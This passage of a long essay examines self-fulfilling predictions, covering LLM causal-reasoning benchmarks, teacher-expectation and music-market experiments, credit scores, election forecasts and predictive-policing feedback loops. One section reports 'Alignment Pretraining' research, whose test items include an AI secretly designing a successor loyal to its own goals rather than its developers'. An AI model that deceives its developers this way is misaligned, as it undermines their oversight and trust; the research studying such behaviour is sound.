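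An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices give no information about the size of these probabilities. They also showed that handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling new environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended their theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything.

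These theorems are consistent with the orbit experiment. Vafa's network only had to predict the next position in solar systems like those in its training data, and many internal rules can do that equally well. Its training did not require accurate predictions under a heavier sun or a different law of gravity. Performing well after many kinds of intervention is a much stronger requirement, and most of those rules would fail it, just as the barometer forecaster would stop being well calibrated if someone moved the needle.

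The first theorem implies that a system without a roughly correct causal model must do badly after at least one intervention, but it doesn't identify which one. It also doesn't establish that training for wider competence will succeed, because records alone often cannot show which variable causes which.

### Language models as experimenters

Language models have an advantage over the orbit network because their training text includes physics textbooks and reports of experiments. But they may not apply this physics to unfamiliar data. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of those times, without saying that the 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor.

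More recent tests let models run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to repair simulated systems whose output had dropped, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. Each system had about 25 controls, and a model could run 15 experiments before recommending a fix and explaining the cause. *ACED* assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so ordinary knowledge of greenhouses did not help. It also included traps, such as confounders, selectively filtered records and controls that improved the reported outcome but not the real one.

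OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of the systems, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models seldom failed because they mistook correlation for causation. They tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the right direction in only 44% of cases, partly because of misleading correlations.

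A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra. Correlations were useful when they guided the choice of which controls to test. No model succeeded more than 6% of the time when the loss had two independent causes, or when a treatment helped one group and harmed another. Schools and hospitals often face both complications.

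The models did much better when the question already specified what to compare than when they had to decide what to investigate. On simple yes-or-no questions about effects and probabilities, nine of the 17 models that Chen and colleagues tested scored at least 96% in at least one version of the test.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models even less direction. They put 12 of them in simulated rooms where one law of physics was different. In one room, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together. The models could move objects and build instruments, but nobody told them to look for anything unusual. Astra both found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did both. Claude Opus 5 identified the law equally often, but never with adequate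 evidence.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a related weakness in tasks based on published science. Models had trouble finding laws that were both accurate and scientifically valid, and did not consistently choose the best of their own candidates. Astra's large lead over the other models suggests these scores will soon be out of date.

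### Predicting how people respond

Randomised trials can measure the effects of particular interventions on people, which gives researchers something to test a model against even though no law of human behaviour is known. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. They had three small, older language models simulate each person's answers.

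On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points, almost as good as the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting effects (a correlation of 0.10).

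Li and Ji then selected the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as anyone without trial results would have to do. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. One source of error was that the models linked beliefs to actions too closely, with a correlation of 0.39 in the simulated answers compared with 0.11 among real people.

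Stronger models also seem to do worse on social questions than on technical ones. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six leading models reasoned better about imagined changes in science and technology than in other fields. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design studies of real social policies, and the best, GPT-5.1, chose the right statistical model only 49.3% of the time.

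But current models can forecast trial results well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans for economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate.

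I think this is the best evidence here that a predictor can be useful for choosing interventions. The models probably do well because their training text describes many earlier trials, so they have learned from the results of deliberate changes as well as from ordinary correlations. They may still be reasoning by analogy with those trials, without a causal model that would let them predict the effects of a very different policy. Vivalt's test cannot show whether they have such a model, although an organisation considering a fairly familiar policy may not need to know.

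A typical credit-scoring model has no such advantage, because it learns from the lender's old records, which usually contain no experiments. A language model might use trials elsewhere to make a reasonable first guess at the effect of charging a borrower more, and the lender could check that guess by randomly varying the charge for some borrowers. However, none of these tests involves a prediction that affects its own outcome, as a credit score can.

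## Experiments that plant false predictions

When a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the teacher may have judged correctly, or the expectation may have helped. School records cannot separate these explanations, because teachers base their expectations on ability and effort, which also affect results. An experiment can separate them by planting a prediction unrelated to the pupils' ability or effort. If a researcher draws names from a hat and tells teachers that these pupils will do well, the named pupils differ from the others only by chance and in what their teachers have heard. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance is then an effect of the prediction.

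In Pearl's notation, the experiment estimates P(good result | do(high forecast)), whereas school records give only P(good result | high forecast). The experiment also estimates one or two points on the curve R that links forecasts to outcomes.

People have to believe the planted prediction, so these experiments often involve deception. If no effect appears, it may be because such predictions have little effect or because nobody believed this one.

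### The pupils who were supposed to bloom

Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, and Lenore Jacobson, a primary school principal in California, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at a school they called Oak School. In 1964 they gave the pupils an ordinary intelligence test, but told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to bloom intellectually. They picked about 20% of the pupils at random and told the teachers that these were the children the test had identified.

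A year later, the 65 named pupils who took the test again had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the other 255 had gained 8.4. The difference of 3.8 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Almost all of it came from the two youngest grades, where the named pupils gained 15.4 and 9.5 points more than their classmates. Those grades had only 19 named pupils between them. In the four older grades, the average advantage was less than a point.

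Rosenthal and Jacobson's 1968 book, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, made the result famous. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the test didn't work for the youngest children. One first-grade class of ordinary pupils had an average "reasoning IQ" of about 31, which would indicate severe intellectual disability. Because the named pupils were chosen by lottery, a bad test would not systematically favour them, but it would add random variation to the scores. With only seven named pupils in the first grade, a few extreme scores could produce a large difference between them and their classmates by chance.

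Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the result at a school in another part of the country and found no effect, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021). That paper also cites *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005), which reports that only slightly more than a third of the replications found a statistically significant effect. A small real effect would produce roughly that share of significant results. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations and every study compared two groups of 100 pupils, about 29% of the studies would reach significance. If there were no effect, only 2 or 3% would do so in the predicted direction.

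Reviewers have disagreed about the size of the effect. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 experiments put the average effect on IQ at 0.11 standard deviations, and found larger effects where teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less when they heard the prediction. Teachers who already know a child have less reason to believe a stranger's test. A 1978 review that Rosenthal co-wrote reported 0.70, but it also covered many kinds of expectation outside schools.

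The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for decades that teachers' expectations match pupils' results mostly because the teachers are right. In *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2007) describes the self-fulfilling part as typically small but occasionally large. Jussim and Harber estimate a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between expectations and later results, after allowing for accuracy. If half of all pupils finish above the average, 55 to 60% of those whose teachers have high expectations of them do so, compared with 40 to 45% of those whose teachers have low ones. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim calls the original experiment's effects "weak, fragile, and fleeting" even at face value, and rates the claim that expectations can raise IQ as weakly established at best.

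Hill and Jones estimated the effect of teachers' expectations without planting false ones. In North Carolina, teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale just after the state test, before they could see the scores. Some teachers consistently rate pupils higher than their results justify. Hill and Jones measured each teacher's optimism using pupils from other years, then checked whether the same pupil scored better in years with a more optimistic teacher. An expectation one level higher raised the score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. The tests were multiple-choice and the teachers did not mark them, so kinder marking cannot explain the gain. Hill and Jones also confirmed that a future teacher's optimism had no influence on a pupil's current scores.

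Optimistic teachers may also differ from pessimistic ones in other ways that help pupils, which random assignment would rule out. Still, the estimate comes from a whole state's schools and is consistent with the lower end of what the experiments found. A 1985 review offers some evidence of how the effect works. It found that teachers give pupils they expect more from a warmer climate, harder material, more feedback on their work and more chances to respond. The warmer climate and harder material had the strongest links to expectations and achievement.

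At Oak School, Rosenthal and Jacobson planted only favourable predictions. Telling teachers that randomly chosen children would fail would have been hard to justify, so the experiment provides little evidence about the unfavourable predictions that most worry critics of scoring systems. Jussim and Harber consider it unclear whether teachers' self-fulfilling expectations do more harm than good overall, though they think the effects may be stronger among pupils from stigmatised groups.

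### A music chart turned upside down

Planting unfavorable information about songs raises fewer ethical concerns than planting it about people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided into separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The choices of the first group provided a measure of each song's appeal without this influence, which most studies of self-fulfilling predictions lack.

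Download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. But appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

That experiment showed participants true download counts. Two years later, in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) planted false counts in a market with 12,207 participants. They let a true ranking of 48 songs form, then inverted it in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. After that, they let real downloads update the counts without further interference.

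For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. In the inverted worlds, popularity also reflected appeal less accurately, and visitors downloaded fewer songs in total. Perhaps people who tried the supposed hits first were disappointed and left.

The best songs recovered even though songs at the bottom of the chart get few listeners. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a mechanism in which enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option that their choices raise its count and give others a reason to choose it too. In a hypothetical chart of two songs, the better one starts with a false count of 10 downloads and the worse one with 90. If 40% of visitors download whichever song is ahead and 60% choose the better one, the better song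 catches up after 400 more downloads. If 60% follow the chart instead, the better song gets only 40% of new downloads and the false ranking never corrects itself.

A small difference between two markets can therefore determine whether a planted prediction fades or lasts indefinitely. The music experiment also made independent judgement easy, since anyone could listen to a song for free before choosing. A lender can't try out a loan before making it, and it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

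### Borrowers who saw their own scores

The school and music experiments planted predictions made by people or by a crowd. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested predictions from a machine-learning model and showed them to the people they were about. Its 566 participants played the borrower in an investment game. An investor with 10 units of money, each worth 10 cents, could keep them or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount, including nothing.

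Before the game, participants answered a questionnaire, and a model trained on earlier players used the answers to predict whether each participant would return more than 10 units. In the baseline condition, participants heard nothing about a prediction. In the other four, they learned that either the model or human experts had made one, and that the investor either had or had not seen it.

| What borrowers learned | Repaid after a favourable prediction | Repaid after an unfavourable prediction |
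|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, investor saw it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model's prediction, investor did not see it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts' prediction, investor saw it | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts' prediction, investor did not see it | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Borrowers in the baseline repaid 12.15 units on average. Those who saw a favourable prediction from the model repaid 1.3 units more, and those who saw an unfavourable one repaid 3 units less when the investor had also seen the prediction. This is some evidence that unfavourable predictions have a larger effect than favourable ones, which the Oak School experiment could not test.

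Bauer and Gill suggest that a score anchors what people think others expect of them. When an investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, borrowers seem to have assumed that the investor didn't expect much back, and used this as an excuse to repay less. They guessed that such an investor expected only 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 in the baseline. They formed a similar belief when the prediction came from human experts, but repaid nearly as much as in the baseline, possibly because overruling an expert looked like an act of trust.

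Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to classify people as naturally generous or not, so that they could find out which predictions had changed behaviour. Generous people who saw the model's unfavourable prediction, and knew that the investor had seen it, repaid 9.49 units instead of 13.73. Less generous people who saw a favourable one repaid 12.46 instead of 9.41. Correct predictions had no significant effect, which makes sense because the prediction had only two values. Someone who already intends to repay 14 units doesn't have to change anything to match "more than 10". The classification is rough, since it correctly identified who would repay more than 10 units in only 63% of baseline cases.

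The model appeared more accurate once people had seen its predictions, with an AUC of 0.603 among borrowers who knew that both they and the investor had seen the score, compared with 0.567 in the baseline. The same mechanism gave the invented lender's random labels an AUC of 0.60. But with only about 115 people in each condition, a difference this small could easily be chance, and the changes in repayment are much stronger evidence.

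Bauer and Gill had each participant say how much they would repay under each prediction before learning which one was theirs. This let them observe everyone's response to a wrong score, which is normally impossible, but seeing the two predictions side by side may have encouraged people to give different answers. The borrowers also risked nothing by repaying little, whereas real borrowers face late fees and damaged credit records. An unfavourable score might therefore change real borrowers' behaviour less, at least through this route.

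### Election forecasts and turnout

Simon's bandwagon and underdog effects concern whom people vote for, but a forecast can also affect whether they vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), using forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning.

Forecasts stated as a chance of winning can make a close race look lopsided. In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues described an imaginary Senate race and randomly varied the forecast. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5%. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which was the same forecast in another form, expected 64.6%.

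In an experiment on behaviour, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Players started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that they were told was based on a poll of the players, but it was actually random. When one team's forecast chance of winning was 70% instead of 50%, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower. At 90%, it was 6.9 points lower. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect on voting.

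Players did not calculate carefully. They seem to have judged only roughly whether the race was still open. Voting made financial sense only if one vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which is very unlikely except in a tiny or nearly tied election. Telling players that their group had about 32 or about 512 members made no detectable difference.

Lower turnout does not necessarily change who wins. Suppose that 52% of citizens support the leader, 48% support the opponent, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If a forecast reduces turnout by 6.9 points on both sides, the leader still gets 52% of the votes. If it reduces turnout only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets 49% and loses, contrary to the forecast. The game provided no evidence that players on the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts hurt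 Hillary Clinton in 2016 because they appeared mostly in media with liberal audiences, but this part of the argument rests on survey correlations.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite field experiments in which phone calls about polls showing a closer race raised turnout among the people reached, while postcards with similar messages had no detectable effect, though few people may have read them. They also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after mainland exit polls had come out. This effect is much larger, but an exit poll on election day gives voters something close to the actual result.

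On the night of the 2018 US elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Odds on a betting market moved the same way, and US government bond yields rose slightly. The mistake was similar to planting a false forecast, but traders may have been reacting to the same early counts, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. The forecast could also affect prices much more easily than it could affect the election, because most people had already voted.

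How much a forecast can influence voters also depends on the kind of election. In *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog, one contributor argues that polls can influence voters in many ways in a primary, where several similar candidates belong to the same party, but much less in a contest between two parties. Similarly, in the song experiment, the best and worst songs usually ended up near the ranks they deserved, and the download counts had the most influence on the songs in between.

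### Descriptions of AI in training data

A related experiment plants descriptions of AI in a language model. Developers build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and in post-training it learns to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from them how an AI behaves, it may act that way when someone addresses it as an AI.

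In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The last two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

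The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers intended. In one example, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

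| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that the documents did not cover. The evidence that negative descriptions make models worse is much weaker. The extra documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the covered questions and did not raise them on the others. Because answering at random would give 50%, the increase could also mean that the model's preferences became weaker rather than worse. Filtering had a bigger effect, but it also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI.

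After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training. The benefit of good examples also persisted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them gave 9% misaligned answers after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, it scored about four points lower than the ordinary model on average in tests of general ability.

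Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a top-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, which could explain a six-point change much more easily than a fall from 45% to 9%. The models were also far smaller than current leading ones, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting over many steps with real tools.

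Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment or alignment. The term fits if one thinks of the training text as a prediction about AI systems. The model fulfills that prediction by learning a pattern and continuing it, so nobody has to believe the prediction or act on it as a teacher or depositor does.

### A single false prediction and a repeated one

In these experiments, a planted prediction usually moved the outcome only part of the way towards itself, because other factors limited its effect. Pupils' existing ability still mattered, people still found good songs, and even borrowers with an unfavourable score returned about nine units when they could have kept everything.

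If a false prediction comes only partly true and each new prediction follows the latest result, the error should fade, as it did in the club secretary's attendance forecasts. Jussim's *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?* reports that four classroom studies, including Oak School, examined whether the effects of teachers' expectations build up over time, and that all four found at least some fading instead. Hill and Jones also found that gains generally did not last into later years. The evidence outside classrooms is still preliminary.

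Hill and Jones found one exception. When a pupil had the same teacher two years running, high expectations in the first year had an even larger effect on the second year's score. I think this result matters most for data-driven systems, because the same scoring system can be used on a person for years. If the score relies on a postcode or an old default, it may repeat the same mistake about that person at every decision, even after new results come in. Suppose that a fifth of any error comes true. A forecast that stayed 10 points too low would then lower a pupil's score by 2 points every year. If each year's learning depended on the last, the losses could add up to 10 points after five years.

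Many organisations may also use the same score. A pupil's teachers form partly separate opinions, so one teacher may not make the same mistake as another. Jussim accepts that the effects of several teachers' expectations probably add up sometimes, but points out that the usual estimates for classrooms already include this. Those estimates would not include the effect of ten lenders buying an identical score from one company.

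Most of these experiments also left out the decision that a score normally triggers. Bauer and Gill's borrowers chose how much they would repay if the investor trusted them with the money, so the score could affect them only through their beliefs. A real lender might have refused the loan or raised the interest rate, and a school's early warning score might move a pupil to another class. Such decisions can change what a person is able to do, so a deployed system could have larger effects than the modest ones in these experiments. None of the experiments retrained a model on the behaviour it had influenced and then used the new model on the same people. Even Tice and colleagues stopped after one generation, before their models could write text that a later model might learn from.

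## Simulations and field trials of policing and recommendation systems

Most of the experiments in schools, song markets and games planted a prediction once. A police force that uses crime forecasts gets new ones every day, based on records that its own patrols helped create. Officers go where the records show crime, and they record more of it because they are there. In theory, this could keep patrols on the same streets for years, regardless of crime elsewhere. Simulations have repeatedly produced such loops, but field trials have found little sign of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the simulations mostly concerned crimes that officers discover themselves, while the main trial concerned crimes that victims report.

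### Two districts and one officer

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing as draws from an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, red and black. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, which happens with a fixed probability for each district, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The balls serve as both the record of discovered crime and the forecast used to choose the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so a district with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the visits.

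If the two districts have the same crime rate, the patrols should split evenly, but in this model they usually don't. The share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Even with ten of each, one district gets more than 60% of the patrols over a third of the time. The mistake never shows in the records, because twice as many visits to a district produce about twice as many finds.

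An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because earlier officers preferred the red district, will end with 60% red on average. So when the crime rates are equal, the loop tends to preserve an old bias rather than make it worse.

Even a slight difference in the rates makes the result more extreme. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the red district and an 11% chance in the black one, the black district should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that it will eventually get all of the patrols. Black balls multiply 10% faster than red ones, relative to their number, so their share keeps growing.

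The black district's share of patrols can grow extremely slowly, though. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore luck, the share will be about 57% after ten years and will take billions of years to reach 90%. Over any realistic period, early luck affects the share much more than this gradual growth does. The share grows faster when crime rates differ more. It also grows faster when the system discards old records, because recent finds then have more influence on the forecast.

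Police also learn about crime from the public, whose reports need not depend on where officers are. Ensign and colleagues tested the effect of these reports using estimates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, where the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When only crimes discovered by officers counted, that district ended up with all the patrols. When these discoveries and residents' reports had equal weight, their formula gives it about 60%. They emphasise that reports do not remove the error completely, but an error of about three percentage points is far less alarming than sending every patrol to one district. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily.

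Their correction gives less weight to finds in heavily patrolled districts. After a find, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one for the find only if the second ball is the other district's colour. Suppose the red district gets 90% of the patrols and both districts have a 10% crime rate. In 1,000 days, the officer makes about 90 finds in the red district and 10 in the black one. The rule discards about 90% of the red finds and 10% of the black ones, leaving nine of each, so the urn moves back towards an even split. Another version keeps every find but divides each district's total by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for red and 10/0.1 = 100 for black. Statisticians have long used this method for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

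When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs of a real forecasting algorithm in this way, its simulated forecasts varied noisily around the correct ratio. The correction works only if the police know how often they patrol each district and officers are equally good at finding crime in both. If officers search people more readily in one district, the filtered record will still be biased. The urn model also leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime.

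### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known simulation of predictive policing. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with the crime that actually happened, which nobody records in full. They chose drug crime because a national health survey collects self-reports of drug use. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland.

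Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Estimated drug use varied much less and mainly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold forecasting software to many American police forces. It borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in grid square r at time t is

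λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), summed over the square's past crimes, at times tᵢ

Here μᵣ is the square's background rate, θ measures how many further crimes each crime sets off, and ω measures how quickly that effect fades. The formula contains no information about who lives in the square. Yet when Lum and Isaac applied it to each day of 2011, extra patrols based on its results would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

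This result involved no feedback, because the forecasts had not yet changed the records. The algorithm reproduced the existing pattern of enforcement, which Lum and Isaac described as "predicting future policing, not future crime". In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept widening.

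The second simulation assumed the 20%, so it shows what would follow if patrols uncovered more crime, not whether they do. The first simulation depends on whether people use drugs near where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that most drug use happens in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Lum also answers the objection that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, arguing that any reasonable model would reproduce the bias in such records. Still, The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions that police had received.

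### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

PredPol's founders helped produce the main field evidence on predictive policing. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions gave officers daily maps marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know who or what had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

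Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, estimated that patrols reduced crime by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but both estimates were too uncertain to establish that the algorithm was better. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. It also describes a randomised evaluation of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime.

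*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that, in the Los Angeles trial, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests were the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes were about twice as numerous when the algorithm had chosen them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same for both kinds of box in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5% against 14.9%).

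This is good evidence that replacing these analysts with this algorithm did not quickly change who got arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the arrests were fair on either kind of day. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Because it alternated the two methods at random within the same divisions, each method could draw on crime records that included the results of the other's patrols. Any bias that built up in those records could have affected the days assigned to either method, so comparing them might not have revealed it. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for months or years and keep their records separate. It would also need some districts without forecasts, which the Los Angeles trial lacked because it compared only two ways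 of making them.

### A list of people in Chicago

Chicago's police tried to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in gun violence. In March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 people. The model used arrest records to estimate each person's risk of being killed. It counted how many people arrested with that person had later become homicide victims, and how many of those people's own fellow arrestees had also been killed. A police commander made a surprise visit to one man on the list, a 22-year-old with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

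Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found that the list had no detectable effect on the chance of being shot or killed. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on it. But the study was a weak test of whether such a list could prevent violence, because commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most just told officers to make contact with the people named.

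The list does seem to have affected arrests. Within a year, police arrested nine of the people on it for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. After further adjustment, listed people were about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects. If that explains the difference, the list made people on it more likely to be caught without changing how likely they were to shoot someone.

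The evidence for this is thin because the numbers are small and the police did not choose the names at random. Saunders and colleagues also tested five outcomes, and only arrests for shootings showed an effect. If the five tests were independent, at least one result would look this strong by luck about one time in twenty. The researchers found no convincing sign that the extra police attention had led to more shootings, but they could not rule it out.

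The model's developers later reported that, of the 400 people a newer version ranked as highest risk, 29% were involved in gun violence over 18 months. If "involvement" includes arrests, and detectives use the list to look for suspects, being on the list could have led to some of the arrests counted as correct predictions.

### Revealing crime and preventing it

The same patrols can make one crime forecast self-fulfilling and another self-defeating. Suppose a district has 100 burglaries a month, all reported by victims, and 100 drug offences, of which ordinary patrols find ten. Extra patrols prevent seven burglaries and find twice as many drug offences, so recorded burglaries fall from 100 to 93 and recorded drug offences rise from 10 to 20. A model trained on the burglary records will then predict less crime in the district, while one trained on the drug records will predict more.

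The type of crime being forecast probably explains much of the difference between the Oakland and Los Angeles results. In Oakland, Lum and Isaac used drug crime, which seldom has a victim who calls the police, and assumed that patrols would uncover more of it. The Los Angeles forecasts used burglaries and thefts, which owners usually report. Brantingham and colleagues are optimistic only about forecasts of that kind. They accept that pessimism may be justified for forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

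Using victims' reports weakens the loop, but it doesn't guarantee unbiased data. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac point out that willingness to call the police varies with how much a community trusts them. Patrols can also make a correct prediction look wrong by deterring the burglaries it forecast, and the force may then withdraw patrols that were working.

The studies also covered very different lengths of time. The Los Angeles trial lasted five and a half to eight months in each division, Lum and Isaac simulated a year, and Ensign and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as the number of patrols approaches infinity. A feedback loop that develops slowly might not show up in a trial of a few months.

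### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems to assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data, such as someone's nationality, address or debts, to judge what that person is like. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

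The word "solely" makes the ban fairly narrow. The Act allows tools that combine profiling with other evidence about a person's risk of offending, and tools that predict who will become a victim. It classes both as high-risk when police use them and imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but those duties do not apply yet. Chicago's first model might have fallen outside the ban because it predicted who would be killed, but using its list to look for suspects would have made that argument much weaker.

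The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places because they do not assess individuals, so the systems in the urn model and the Oakland simulation would mostly remain legal. The ban protects people from suspicion based on their characteristics alone, which is a different problem from feedback.

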